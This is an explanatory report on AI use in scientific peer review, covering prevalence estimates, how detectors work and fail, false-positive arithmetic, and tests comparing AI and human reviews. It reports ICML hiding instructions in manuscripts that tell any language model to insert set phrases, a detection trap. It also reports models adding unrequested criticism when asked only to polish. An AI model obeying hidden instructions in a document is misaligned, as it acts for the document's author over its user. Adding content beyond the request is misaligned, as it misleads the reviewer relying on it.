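When the models discussed the papers and read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), a news report on the study. Mueller and colleagues also tried six remedies, including instructions that discouraged conformity and a more varied set of models, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the scores.

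The researchers then had nine AI systems read the reviews and decide whether to accept each paper. In one case, after reading AI reviews, all nine accepted a paper that the conference had rejected. When they read the original human reviews instead, most agreed with the conference. Newsroom America reports that all nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2 percent of submissions when they had AI reviews and on 5.8 percent when they had human ones.

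The conference's decision is an imperfect measure, because two human committees often disagree about the same paper, and the nine systems may sometimes have been right. Their unanimity is still weak evidence that they were, because all nine used the same AI reviews. The study's main count of missed weaknesses also somewhat understates how well the models did, because it gives them no credit for problems that only they noticed.

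Errors that every reviewer misses are harder for an editor to notice than objections that reviewers share. In Litvak's experiment, every system missed the same seven of the 100 planted errors. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. An editor who had collected a review from every system would have had differently worded reports, none of which mentioned the missing information.

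## How many peer reviews are written by AI?

In the best-known count, the AI-detection company Pangram Labs classified 21 percent of the reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference as fully AI-written. Journal counts cover fewer reviews and are mostly lower, from about 5 percent at ten cancer journals in 2024 to 12 percent at *Nature Communications* in 2025. No count covers journals in general. Researchers also define an AI review differently, so their figures can differ widely without contradicting each other.

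### Two ways of counting

Most researchers run a detector on each review and report the share it flags. Others estimate the AI-written share of a whole collection without classifying individual reviews. They compare how often certain words appear in the collection with how often people and language models use them, then calculate what mix of human and AI writing would produce those frequencies.

One word is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that "commendable" appears in 1 percent of the sentences in reviews from before ChatGPT, and in 11 percent of the sentences in reviews that researchers generated with a model. (These figures are invented.) If the word appears in 2 percent of the sentences in a new collection, the estimated share of AI sentences is

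(2 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 10 percent.

Liang and colleagues applied the method to peer review in *Monitoring AI-modified content at scale* (2024). They used many words at once, which is more reliable than using one, because a passing fashion for a single word would look like AI. They then looked for the AI share that made the observed text most probable, a technique called maximum likelihood estimation. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* notes that the approach works better for a collection of reviews than for individual ones. Over thousands of sentences, one reviewer's fondness for an odd adjective has little effect on the estimate.

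Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the review text at several computer-science conferences. The estimate was highest for EMNLP, a conference on language processing, and was 10.6 percent for ICLR 2024 (Shen and Wang, 2026, *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*). Liang and colleagues found no significant evidence of ChatGPT use at the Nature portfolio of journals.

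These figures are shares of text, so they don't show how many reviews contain AI writing. If 10 percent of sentences come from a model, one review in ten may be entirely AI-written, or every review may have a few AI sentences. The method also assumes that people's and models' word choices stay the same. The estimate would rise if researchers picked up "commendable" from reading chatbot output, even if none of them used a chatbot to write a review, and it would fall if a new model stopped using the word.

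Estimates for ICLR 2024 differ considerably by method. Shen and Wang's detector, which classifies whole reviews, flagged 7.3 percent of them, compared with Liang and colleagues' estimate of 10.6 percent of sentences. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* lists a third estimate, that at least 15.8 percent of reviews had AI assistance. All three could be right, since a review with one AI paragraph counts as AI-assisted but may not look AI-generated as a whole.

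### Conferences

Pangram scanned 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews of 19,490 papers, according to the news story that Pam reposted. The company's software sorted the reviews into five grades: fully human-written, three levels of AI editing or assistance, and fully AI-generated. Emi reports that the software graded 15,899 reviews, or 21 percent, as fully AI-generated, and that over half of all reviews had some AI involvement.

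Pangram also ran the software on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT. It wrongly labeled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited and 1 in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited, and it labeled none as fully AI-generated. Pangram ran this test itself, but errors this rare could not produce the 21 percent figure.

The scan does not show how many reviewers broke ICLR's rules, which allowed them to use a language model if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. However, Emi notes that having a model write the entire review could violate the conference's code of ethics.

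Emi also found that reviews with more AI text gave papers higher scores. Using AI to polish a review's wording should not change the score, so Emi concludes that reviewers were also using AI to judge the papers. That is plausible, but lenient or hurried reviewers may also be more likely to use a chatbot.

Shen and Wang trained a detector on human-written ICLR reviews from 2021 and on reviews they had generated with the model DeepSeek Reasoner, then ran it unchanged on a sample of reviews from each later edition of the conference. It flagged 2 of 1,937 reviews in 2022, none of 1,887 in 2023, 133 of 1,818 in 2024 and 392 of 1,961 (20 percent) in 2025. Pangram's figure for 2026 is only one percentage point higher, but the two detectors differ too much to conclude that AI use has levelled off.

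The most informative figures from 2026 come from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had 17,886 reviewers. Its organisers put each main-track reviewer under one of two rules. One banned language models, while the other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used Pangram to classify a sample of the reviews as human-written, AI-generated or a mixture.

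Pangram classed 52.2 percent of the reviews as human-written for papers under the ban, and 37.0 percent for papers under the looser rule. The organisers randomly assigned some of the reviewers who were willing to work under either rule, and among these the figures were 48.2 and 35.4 percent. The ban therefore reduced the use of AI, but Pangram still flagged about half of the reviews under it as containing AI-generated text.

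Two other measures gave much lower figures for reviewers under the ban. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5 percent of them said they had used a language model. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its output. This method flagged about 1.5 percent of roughly 53,000 reviews.

The trap could only catch a reviewer who uploaded the paper and left both phrases in the review. The survey missed people whom the organisers had already caught, and others who broke the rule may not have wanted to answer. Pangram's figure could overstate rule-breaking, because the ban exempted ordinary spelling and grammar checkers, some of which may now rewrite sentences in ways that look AI-generated. The three figures leave a wide range for the number of reviews in which a model supplied the judgments.

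### Journals

Shen and Wang ran a similar test on *Nature Communications*, with a detector trained on that journal's reviews from 2021.

| Year | Reviews in sample | Flagged as AI-generated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 348 | 0 | 0% |
| 2023 | 287 | 1 | 0.35% |
| 2024 | 460 | 8 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 406 | 50 | 12.3% |

The largest jump came between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. Liang and colleagues found no rise at Nature-portfolio journals, but Shen and Wang suggest that this earlier study probably included only reviews from before 2024. At this journal, at least, AI-written reviews seem to have arrived later than at the conferences.

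The 2025 figure comes from only 406 reviews, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 9 to 16 percent. The sample also excludes reviews of rejected papers, because *Nature Communications* publishes reviews only for papers it accepts.

A publisher can avoid that gap by checking its own files. Evanko and Di Natale did this for ten journals of their employer, the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). Their study, *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, presented at the 2025 Peer Review Congress, covered 29,544 sets of reviewer comments from 2021 to 2024. A detector found AI-generated text in 348 of the 7,211 sets from 2024, or 4.8 percent. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) identifies the detector as Pangram's.

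The rise at these journals began in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The number of flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of 2023, after the publisher banned AI for peer review, and then began to rise again. The data stop at the end of 2024, just after the big jump at *Nature Communications*, so the share at the cancer journals may well be higher than 4.8 percent today.

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,389 reviews that the management journal *Organization Science* received between January 2021 and February 2026. It used Pangram to score each review from 0 percent (fully human-written) to 100 percent (fully AI-generated), and treated scores below 15 percent as little or no AI use. More than 30 percent of the journal's reviews now show some AI use. The fastest-growing group scores between 30 and 70 percent, a range that the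 editors' own experiments suggest means substantial use of AI in the writing.

Few of the reviews were mostly AI-generated. The editors compared human reviews with those scoring above 70 percent, and only 118 reviews from more than three years appear to be in the second group. The journal's 30 percent includes reviews with only partial AI use, so it is best compared with the "over half" that Pangram found at ICLR, which also includes such reviews. The journal's figure leaves out reviews submitted as PDF files, about a fifth of the total.

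Some AI-assisted writing still scores below the 15 percent threshold. Gartenberg and colleagues used AI to help outline and phrase their own article, then revised it extensively by hand. It scored 8.8 percent, so it would count as human-written by their standard.

### What reviewers report

Journals can also ask reviewers directly, but few admit to using AI when their names are attached. Thirteen journals in the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, require reviewers to answer a question about it. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues report in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that from September 2023 to May 2025, no more than 0.9 percent of reviewers at any of these journals declared using AI. They think underreporting is likely and suggest that guidance forbidding such use may explain the low numbers.

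Surveys about reviewing in general give far higher figures. *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025), from the publisher Frontiers, reports that 53 percent of reviewers use AI tools, based on answers from 1,645 researchers. In IOP Publishing's *AI and peer review 2025* (2025), a survey of physical scientists, 32 percent said they had used generative AI when reviewing. IOP Publishing contrasts this with 12 percent in a 2024 Wiley survey, but the surveys reached different people, so the difference is only a rough guide to growth.

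A survey of this kind counts people who use AI, so it gives little indication of how many reviews involve it. Someone who tried a chatbot on one of their ten reviews counts as a user. Reviewers also use AI for different tasks. In IOP Publishing's survey, the most common use was to improve the flow and grammar of a review they had already written. The next most common was to digest or summarise the manuscript, which may leave no trace in the wording of the review.

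### Correcting a count for detector errors

A detector misses some AI-written reviews and wrongly flags some human ones, so the share it flags is rarely the true share. The flags come from two groups:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

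The calculation is the same as for "commendable", because a flag, like the word, appears at a higher rate in AI text than in human text.

If a detector catches 95 percent of AI-written reviews, wrongly flags 0.5 percent of human-written ones, and flags 21 percent of all reviews, the true share of AI-written reviews is (21 − 0.5) / (95 − 0.5), or about 21.7 percent. This is close to the flagged share because the false alarms partly offset the missed reviews.

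If a detector with the same sensitivity and a false positive rate of 1 percent flags 2 percent of reviews, the true share is (2 − 1) / (95 − 1), or about 1.1 percent. About half of the 20 reviews it flags per 1,000 are human-written.

Low counts are sensitive to small changes in the false positive rate. In the second example, raising the rate from 0.5 to 2 percent would lower the estimated true share from 1.6 percent to zero. In the first example, the same increase would lower it only from 21.7 to 20.4 percent.

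When a detector flags only a small share of reviews, it matters a great deal whether the researchers measured its false positive rate on similar reviews. Evanko and Di Natale tested theirs on AACR reviews from before ChatGPT, and it flagged 4 of 12,908, or 0.03 percent. If the detector's sensitivity is 95 percent, their reported 4.8 percent should be corrected to about 5.0 percent. That estimate is solid for such a low figure, unless reviewers have since begun to write more like chatbots.

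The 2024 figure for *Nature Communications* is much less certain. The detector flagged 1 of the 635 reviews from 2022 and 2023, but with a sample of that size, its true false positive rate could be nearly 0.9 percent. At that rate, about half of the eight flags in 2024 would be mistakes. The 50 flags in 2025 are too many to be explained by false positives at that rate.

When a detector flags many reviews, missing AI-written ones is usually a bigger source of error than wrongly flagging human ones. Gartenberg and colleagues cite an independent 2025 evaluation in which Pangram missed between 0.45 and 3.8 percent of AI texts, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 human texts. Less is known about Shen and Wang's detector, which was trained on the output of a single model. They say it is unclear how well it recognises reviews from ChatGPT or Gemini.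 If it caught only 60 percent of AI-written reviews, the true share at *Nature Communications* in 2025 would be about 20 percent instead of 12.

Some detectors do far worse. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* lists a biomedical test in which detectors classed 82.8 percent of AI reviews as human (a sensitivity of about 17 percent). A low count from such software would give an editor almost no evidence that few reviews were written by AI.

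### Why conference figures may not apply to journals

Shen and Wang's results suggest that the gap between conferences and journals was once very wide. The 20 percent figure for ICLR 2025 covers reviews from late 2024, because ICLR collects its reviews in the autumn before the conference. Their figure for *Nature Communications* was 1.7 percent for all of 2024. The two detectors were trained separately and the periods only partly match, but the difference seems too large to attribute to measurement.

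Reviewers probably use AI partly because of their working conditions, such as having several reviews due by one deadline. Those who broke ICML's rules on AI often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what the rules allowed.

ICML also required qualified authors to review other submissions, which it calls reciprocal reviewing. Someone who reviews because their own paper depends on it may put in less effort than someone who accepted an invitation out of interest in the manuscript. None of these studies measured that effect separately, and machine-learning researchers might use AI more than other scientists whether or not they are required to review.

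The rate of AI use also differs between journals. In the Frontiers survey, 77 percent of researchers in China and 31 percent in North America had used AI for peer review, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). Two journals in the same field could have quite different rates if they recruit reviewers in different countries. The figures from *Organization Science* also show that partial AI use has become common well outside computer science. To find the rate at a particular journal, an editor would do better to test that journal's own reviews, including some from before ChatGPT, than to use a figure from ICLR.

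### How AI-edited reviews blur the counts

The correction formula treats every review as either human-written or AI-written, but many are a mix of both. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often classed human-written reviews as AI-written after a language model had polished them. Any count of AI-written reviews may therefore include AI-edited ones. Evanko and Di Natale say they could not distinguish fully AI-generated text from text that AI had translated or edited.

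Polishing is common enough to affect the totals. In the ICML survey it was the most frequent use of AI, reported by 73.8 percent, ahead of understanding the paper at 66.5 percent. Pangram tries to account for this with five grades, but they measure only wording, so a review that a chatbot translated from the reviewer's own notes could still get the top grade.

The opposite error, missing a review that relied on AI, is harder to measure. If a reviewer takes objections from a model but writes them up without its help, a detector will probably class the review as human-written. Even a perfectly accurate count of AI text would leave out such a review.

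The ICML survey comes closer to counting judgments taken from AI because reviewers reported their own use. Under the looser rule, 36.5 percent admitted at least one forbidden use. These ranged from having a model write the whole review to asking it to suggest questions for the authors, so this group includes people who took only a small part of their review from AI.

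## Can an editor tell that a review was written by AI?

An editor with a good detector can usually tell when a language model has written a whole review. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja et al., 2026) found that two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, caught more than 95 percent of fully AI-written reviews. Pangram flagged none of the reviews that people had written unaided, and GPTZero flagged 1 percent. Often, though, an editor most wants to know whether a reviewer took their opinions from a model or only used it to improve their English, and neither detector could reliably distinguish the two.

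Experienced readers are poor at detecting AI writing without software. In *Confidence without consensus?*, a 2026 study of urology abstracts, reviewers could not reliably tell AI-written abstracts from human ones, and they rated Claude's as nearly as human as the real ones. Their confidence did not predict their accuracy. Editors may do somewhat better with reviews, because they also know the paper and the reviewer.

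### How a trained detector works

The developer of a trained detector collects texts whose origin it knows and labels each one "human" or "AI". Texts from before ChatGPT are the safest human examples. Pangram pairs its human texts with closely matching AI ones, because the software might otherwise learn to distinguish subjects rather than human and AI writing.

The developer then uses these examples to train a classifier, a program that gives each text a score. Training corrects the program slightly after each mistake, until AI texts mostly score high and human texts mostly score low. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Pangram also reports training repeatedly on difficult human texts to push its false positive rate towards zero.

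Pangram compares detecting AI writing to identifying an author. Writing a sentence involves many small choices, and a chatbot built to give clear, helpful answers tends to make the same ones repeatedly.

Finally, the developer sets a threshold, the score above which the detector labels a text as AI. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text. If a human review scores 0.62 and an AI-written one scores 0.58, no threshold classifies both correctly. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested four detectors on about 2,000 human-written passages and AI versions of them. They suggest that an institution first decide what rate of false accusations it can tolerate, then compare how much AI text each detector catches within that limit.

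A trained detector can be less accurate on text from a model that was not included in its training. When Saha and colleagues trained their own classifier on reviews from five models, it wrongly flagged 1.4 percent of the human reviews that those models had polished. When they left one model, Qwen, out of the training, the classifier wrongly flagged 11.5 percent of the human reviews that Qwen had polished. Developers therefore have to keep retraining their detectors as new models appear.

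Some free detectors need no labelled examples. They measure a text's perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts each next word, and treat very predictable text as probably AI-written.

Neither type of detector gives the editor any evidence to check. Plagiarism software shows the copied passage, but a detector returns only a label and a score. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that nobody can cross-check such a result, and that reading the score as the detector's degree of certainty can be misleading.

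### How accurate current detectors are

Saha and colleagues' test is the most useful for editors because it used peer reviews, although they came from machine-learning and language-processing conferences, not journals. The researchers started with 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier. They had language models write new reviews of the same papers, or rework the human ones, with different amounts of human input. The table shows how often three detectors labelled each kind of review as AI in the harder part of the test, which used newer models such as GPT-5 and more varied instructions.

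| Kind of review | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT (free) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written from the paper and the conference's guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
| The same, with general advice on reviewing added | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% |
| AI-written from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| Human-written, polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Human-written, no AI | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

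The first two rows give each detector's sensitivity, and the last row gives its false positive rate on reviews written without AI. Those reviews had been online for years, so Pangram and GPTZero may have trained on some of them, which would make their false positive rates look too low.

That objection applies less to the result from the American Association for Cancer Research, because journals normally keep reviewers' comments confidential. A detector flagged only 4 of 12,908 older sets of comments at the association's journals. Evanko and Di Natale conclude that detection is possible "with virtually no false positives".

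*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also found very low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero, on essays applicants submitted before ChatGPT. Both rates rose, Pangram's considerably, when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use, so an editor should be very cautious about treating a "mixed" verdict as evidence against a reviewer.

Tests on other kinds of writing give similar results. In June 2026, Epoch AI ran three detectors on 495 passages of blogging, fiction and science from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 passages of fiction. The three missed at most 2 of 297 AI passages written from a simple request. But when the models imitated particular scientists' styles, each detector missed about a quarter of the passages or slightly more, so an editor can't rely on a "human" result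 to rule out AI writing.

The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognised human texts, while some other detectors got every one wrong. Good detectors can also disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on 108 of the first group and 10 of the second, and nobody knows which detector was right about those articles.

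Pangram claims to be wrong in only 1 of 24,000 cases, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026). Most independent tests are far too small to check that. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6 percent of human passages would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on 495 of them. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified 200 human and 200 AI texts, but a sample that small is consistent with an error rate even higher than 0.6 percent.

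In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) criticises Pangram for publishing case studies that cover only one kind of error, labelling human text as AI. Software that called every text human would never make this error, but it would be useless. Bender also distrusts perfect scores, which often come from a faulty test or from test texts that were in the training data. These are good reasons to prefer outside tests that measure both this error and the failure to detect AI text, such as the test by Saha and colleagues.

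Tests on old texts also can't show how well a detector works on what people write today. The journalist Alex Kirshner, quoted in The Week, worries about having started to "internalize" how a chatbot thinks, and rewrites sentences so that Pangram won't flag them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found no false flags among research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9 percent of those from 2023 to 2025. Much of that increase probably reflects real AI use. If some of it comes from people who now write more like chatbots, tests on older texts won't reveal those false flags.

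### An earlier test with papers from *eLife*

Detectors gained a bad reputation among editors partly because the early ones were unreliable. In *Evaluating the potential risks of employing large language models in peer review*, Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2025) had Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, write reviews, refutations, requests for citations and recommendations to reject for 20 cancer biology papers from the journal *eLife*. The detector GPTZero classed 82.8 percent of the responses as human. Another detector, ZeroGPT, misclassified 60 percent, according to Briefly's *'A serious problem'*, a summary of *Nature*'s report on the study.

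So GPTZero caught about 17 percent of the AI text in that test, compared with about 96 percent of fully AI-written reviews in Saha and colleagues' test. The two tests used different models and papers, and the earlier one also included text other than full reviews, but the gap is so large that GPTZero has almost certainly improved.

The result still matters to editors who use the first free detector they find. Binoculars, another free detector, caught only about 22 percent of the fully AI-written reviews in the harder part of Saha and colleagues' test.

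### What one flagged review means

Suppose that editors at two journals each run 1,000 reviews through a detector that catches 90 percent of AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written ones. AI-written reviews are ten times as common at the first journal as at the second.

| | If 20% are AI-written | If 2% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written reviews | 200 | 20 |
| AI-written and flagged | 180 | 18 |
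| Human-written reviews | 800 | 980 |
| Human-written but flagged | 8 | 9.8 |
| Chance that a flagged review is AI-written | 180 / 188 = 96% | 18 / 27.8 = 65% |

The same detector's flags are far less reliable at the second journal because human-written reviews outnumber AI-written ones there by 49 to 1. If a journal like that received 300 reviews a year, the detector would flag about eight, including about three written by people. An editor who accused all eight reviewers would falsely accuse about three unpaid volunteers.

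A lower false positive rate makes a detector's flags much more reliable. At the 0.03 percent that the cancer publisher measured, the chance that a flagged review at the second journal was written by AI would rise from 65 to 98 percent. Editors can check whether a detector does as well at their own journal by running it on reviews from before ChatGPT, but they need many reviews. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of 300 human reviews. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 reviews.

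Polished reviews further reduce the chance that a flagged review was written by AI. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 reviews are AI-written and that a chatbot has polished another 200. The detector flags 90 percent of the AI-written reviews, 3 percent of the polished ones and 0.03 percent of the rest. It flags 18 AI-written reviews, 6 polished ones and an occasional unaided one, so the chance falls to about 74 percent. Almost all the wrongly flagged reviewers would have used AI only for the wording.

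A flag is stronger evidence when the editor already has a good reason to suspect the review. If the editor puts the chance that AI wrote it at 50 percent beforehand, a flag from the detector in the table raises that to about 99 percent. This works only if the suspicion comes from something other than the writing style. An editor who became suspicious because the review sounded like ChatGPT has probably noticed much the same features that the detector detects, so the flag adds less than it seems to.

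### What a detector cannot settle

A detector can't show whether the reviewer read the paper. Saha and colleagues generated some reviews from lists of a human reviewer's main points, expanding an average of 163 words to 679. Pangram labelled 92.6 percent of these reviews as AI, even though the main criticisms came from a person who had reviewed the paper. A review generated by someone who uploaded the manuscript without opening it would get the same label.

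A flagged reviewer's claim to have used AI only for polishing is more believable if detectors often flag polished text, but the evidence on how often they do conflicts. Pangram labelled only about 3 percent of Saha and colleagues' polished reviews as AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of human abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. The studies used different texts and editing instructions, and Saha and colleagues counted only clear "AI" verdicts, while the abstract study counted every score above a set threshold. The lower figure is more relevant to reviews, but neither study rules out that a flagged reviewer is telling the truth.

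How often Pangram labels a human review as AI also depends on the kind of help the reviewer used. Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion from the writing assistant Grammarly in 100 human reviews, and Pangram labelled none of them as AI, though it called 11 mixed. When reviews were machine-translated into another language and back into English, Pangram labelled at least 1 percent of them as AI for every combination of language and translator. For reviews polished by a language model, the rate ranged from 0.5 percent with GPT-5 to 5.5 percent with Qwen.

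A reviewer can also truthfully say they only asked a model to polish their draft and still submit the model's opinions. Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes added new criticism, especially if the reviewer attached the manuscript or didn't tell the model to keep the content unchanged. In one example, the "polished" version contained technical points that the reviewer had never made. Pangram labelled as AI around 20 percent of the reviews from such loosely worded requests. Reviewers who use a chatbot this way should compare the result with their draft before submitting it.

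The editor can ask to see the reviewer's own draft, if one still exists. A rough draft with the same objections would be good evidence that the judgments were the reviewer's own. A missing draft would prove little, because many people paste their notes into a chatbot and keep only the final text.

### The risk to people who write in a second language

The worry about second-language writers began with early detectors. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test in which these detectors classed more than half of the English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their writing more predictable. Detectors based on perplexity treat predictable text as a sign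 of AI.

Some detectors still wrongly flag most academic writing by non-native English speakers as AI-written. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. False positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Six detectors flagged at least 88 percent of the manuscripts, three flagged between 17 and 25 percent, and four flagged fewer than 1 percent. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so some of the detectors with high rates may flag nearly all academic English. It did not test Pangram or GPTZero.

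Newer evidence suggests that the bias depends on the detector, the language and the length of the text. Bender quotes a Pangram case study that reports no false positives on 25,996 student essays, including some by pupils still learning English, though Pangram ran the test itself. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the earlier English result. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, the detection company Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts of fewer than 300 words. The reviews in Saha and colleagues' test averaged about 350 words, so many reviews must be shorter than 300.

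Even a detector that never mistakes unaided second-language English for AI writing can put second-language reviewers at a disadvantage, because they have more reason to use AI for translation and polishing. The Scholarly Kitchen's *How the AI Debate Has Changed in Just a Few Short Years* (2025) reports that authors from non-English-speaking countries were twice as likely to use generative AI. If the same is true of reviewers, second-language reviewers will also have more polished reviews mistakenly flagged as AI-written. An editor who follows up only flagged reviews would question them more often, even if they relied on AI for their judgments no more than anyone else.

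### Evidence besides the detector's score

The best additional evidence is something the editor can verify, such as a reference that doesn't exist. One wrong year or misspelled name is weak evidence, but several plausible references that appear in no database are hard to explain without AI. Saha and colleagues report that ICLR used detection software to pick out reviews for senior committee members to examine, and that conferences typically act only when they have verifiable evidence.

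Leftover chatbot phrases, like the one Poisot received, may also indicate how the reviewer used the chatbot. An offer to make the review harsher suggests that the reviewer had at least a draft. A note that the model could not open the supplementary files suggests that the model had the manuscript.

Journals' submission systems usually record when a reviewer accepted the invitation and when the review arrived. If a detailed report on a 40-page paper arrives 20 minutes after the reviewer received the manuscript, the timing is worth asking the reviewer about. The reviewer may have an innocent explanation, such as having read the paper earlier as a preprint or reviewed it for another journal. A normal turnaround time doesn't show that the reviewer worked carefully, because someone can generate a review in a minute and submit it three weeks later.

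An editor can judge a suspected review more fairly by comparing it with the same person's past reviews than with what a typical reviewer might write. Lo Vecchio could compare the suspected reviews only with the reviewers' later replies, and a reply to an author is a different kind of text. An editor may have several full reviews by the same person, perhaps including some from before ChatGPT. If a reviewer used to write half a page of blunt remarks and now sends three pages under neat headings, they may only have started using a chatbot to help with their English, or have a student helping them.

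Comparing a suspect review with an AI-generated review of the same paper is of limited use. Saha and colleagues generated 45 reviews per paper and trained a classifier to judge other reviews by their similarity to these. Depending on how they measured similarity, the classifier wrongly flagged 2 to 4 percent of unaided human reviews and 4 to 8 percent of polished ones. The comparison also requires the editor to give a confidential manuscript to a language model.

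An editor can check whether a reviewer knows the paper by asking about it. A reviewer who called the control group unsuitable should be able to explain which group would have been better and why. A chatbot could also write the answer, especially if the editor asks by email, but a vague or contradictory answer is a reason to give the review little weight, whoever wrote it.

Conferences have also prepared evidence in advance. ICML hid the trap in its 2026 manuscripts and identified 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. A person checked every case. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. This evidence is stronger than a detector's score because it shows that the manuscript itself went into a model. A reviewer who had pasted in only a draft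 review for polishing would not have produced a match.

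## Are AI-written reviews worse than human ones?

In recent tests, reviews from the best AI systems have matched or beaten those of human experts, especially at finding technical faults. The systems do less well at judging whether a paper matters. Most of these tests used a strong model and careful instructions, so the results may not hold when a hurried reviewer pastes a manuscript into a chatbot.

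The answer also depends on who compares the reviews. AI judges and former editors have strongly preferred AI-written reviews. Authors rated them higher than human ones on most points in one large survey, but lower on most points in another study.

### AI models and former editors as judges

The most lopsided result comes from King and Worthington, two Harvard researchers. They used reviews from rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts to comment on faculty members' papers before the authors submit them to a journal. The experts read the whole paper, write at least one and a half to two pages, and focus on helping the author improve the paper. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated their review as high or very high quality. The evidence therefore comes from pre-submission reviews rather than journal or conference reviews, and the human reviews were probably better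 than most that journals receive.

The study covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 write two reviews of each paper. For one, the model received the experts' guidelines and no tools. For the other, it received instructions written for AI and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews without labels showing which was which.

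GPT-5.5 ranked each pair of reviews overall and in up to seven areas: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it in both presentation orders. This prevents a review from winning just because it came first.

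The human review never won overall. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), gives the detailed results. The AI won every comparison on methods, weaknesses and sources, 99 percent of those on figures and tables, and 92 percent in each of the other three areas. On a scale from 0 to 10, GPT-5.5 gave the AI reviews an average of 8.7 and the human ones 6.0. Many of the experts had written nothing about the figures. Without web access, the AI won only 62 percent of the comparisons on sources.

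In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), three former editors of leading journals also compared ten pairs of reviews each, without knowing that AI had written any of them. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The editors appear to have judged the same ten pairs, so the 30 judgments cover only ten papers. They agreed with each other 80 percent of the time, which, combined with the 26 votes, means a majority preferred the AI review for nine of the ten papers. With so few papers, the true share of such papers could be as low as about 56 percent.

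新智元 also points out that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87 percent) than with each other. But GPT-5.5 always chose the AI review, so the 87 percent is just how often the editors chose it too (26 out of 30 times).

King and Worthington then checked whether the reviews described the papers correctly. A model compared individual statements in the reviews with the manuscript and marked a statement as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it. An example of a wrong statement is a complaint that a paper has no robustness checks when Section 5 reports them.

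| | Human reviews | AI reviews (no web access) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks made | 956 | 1,039 |
| Statements found to be wrong | 152 (15.9%) | 57 (5.5%) |
| Reviews with at least one wrong statement | 64.2% | 37.1% |

People rechecked 90 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly faulted Claude. The web-searching version cited 651 references that had a standard identifier. The researchers looked them up, and all of them existed.

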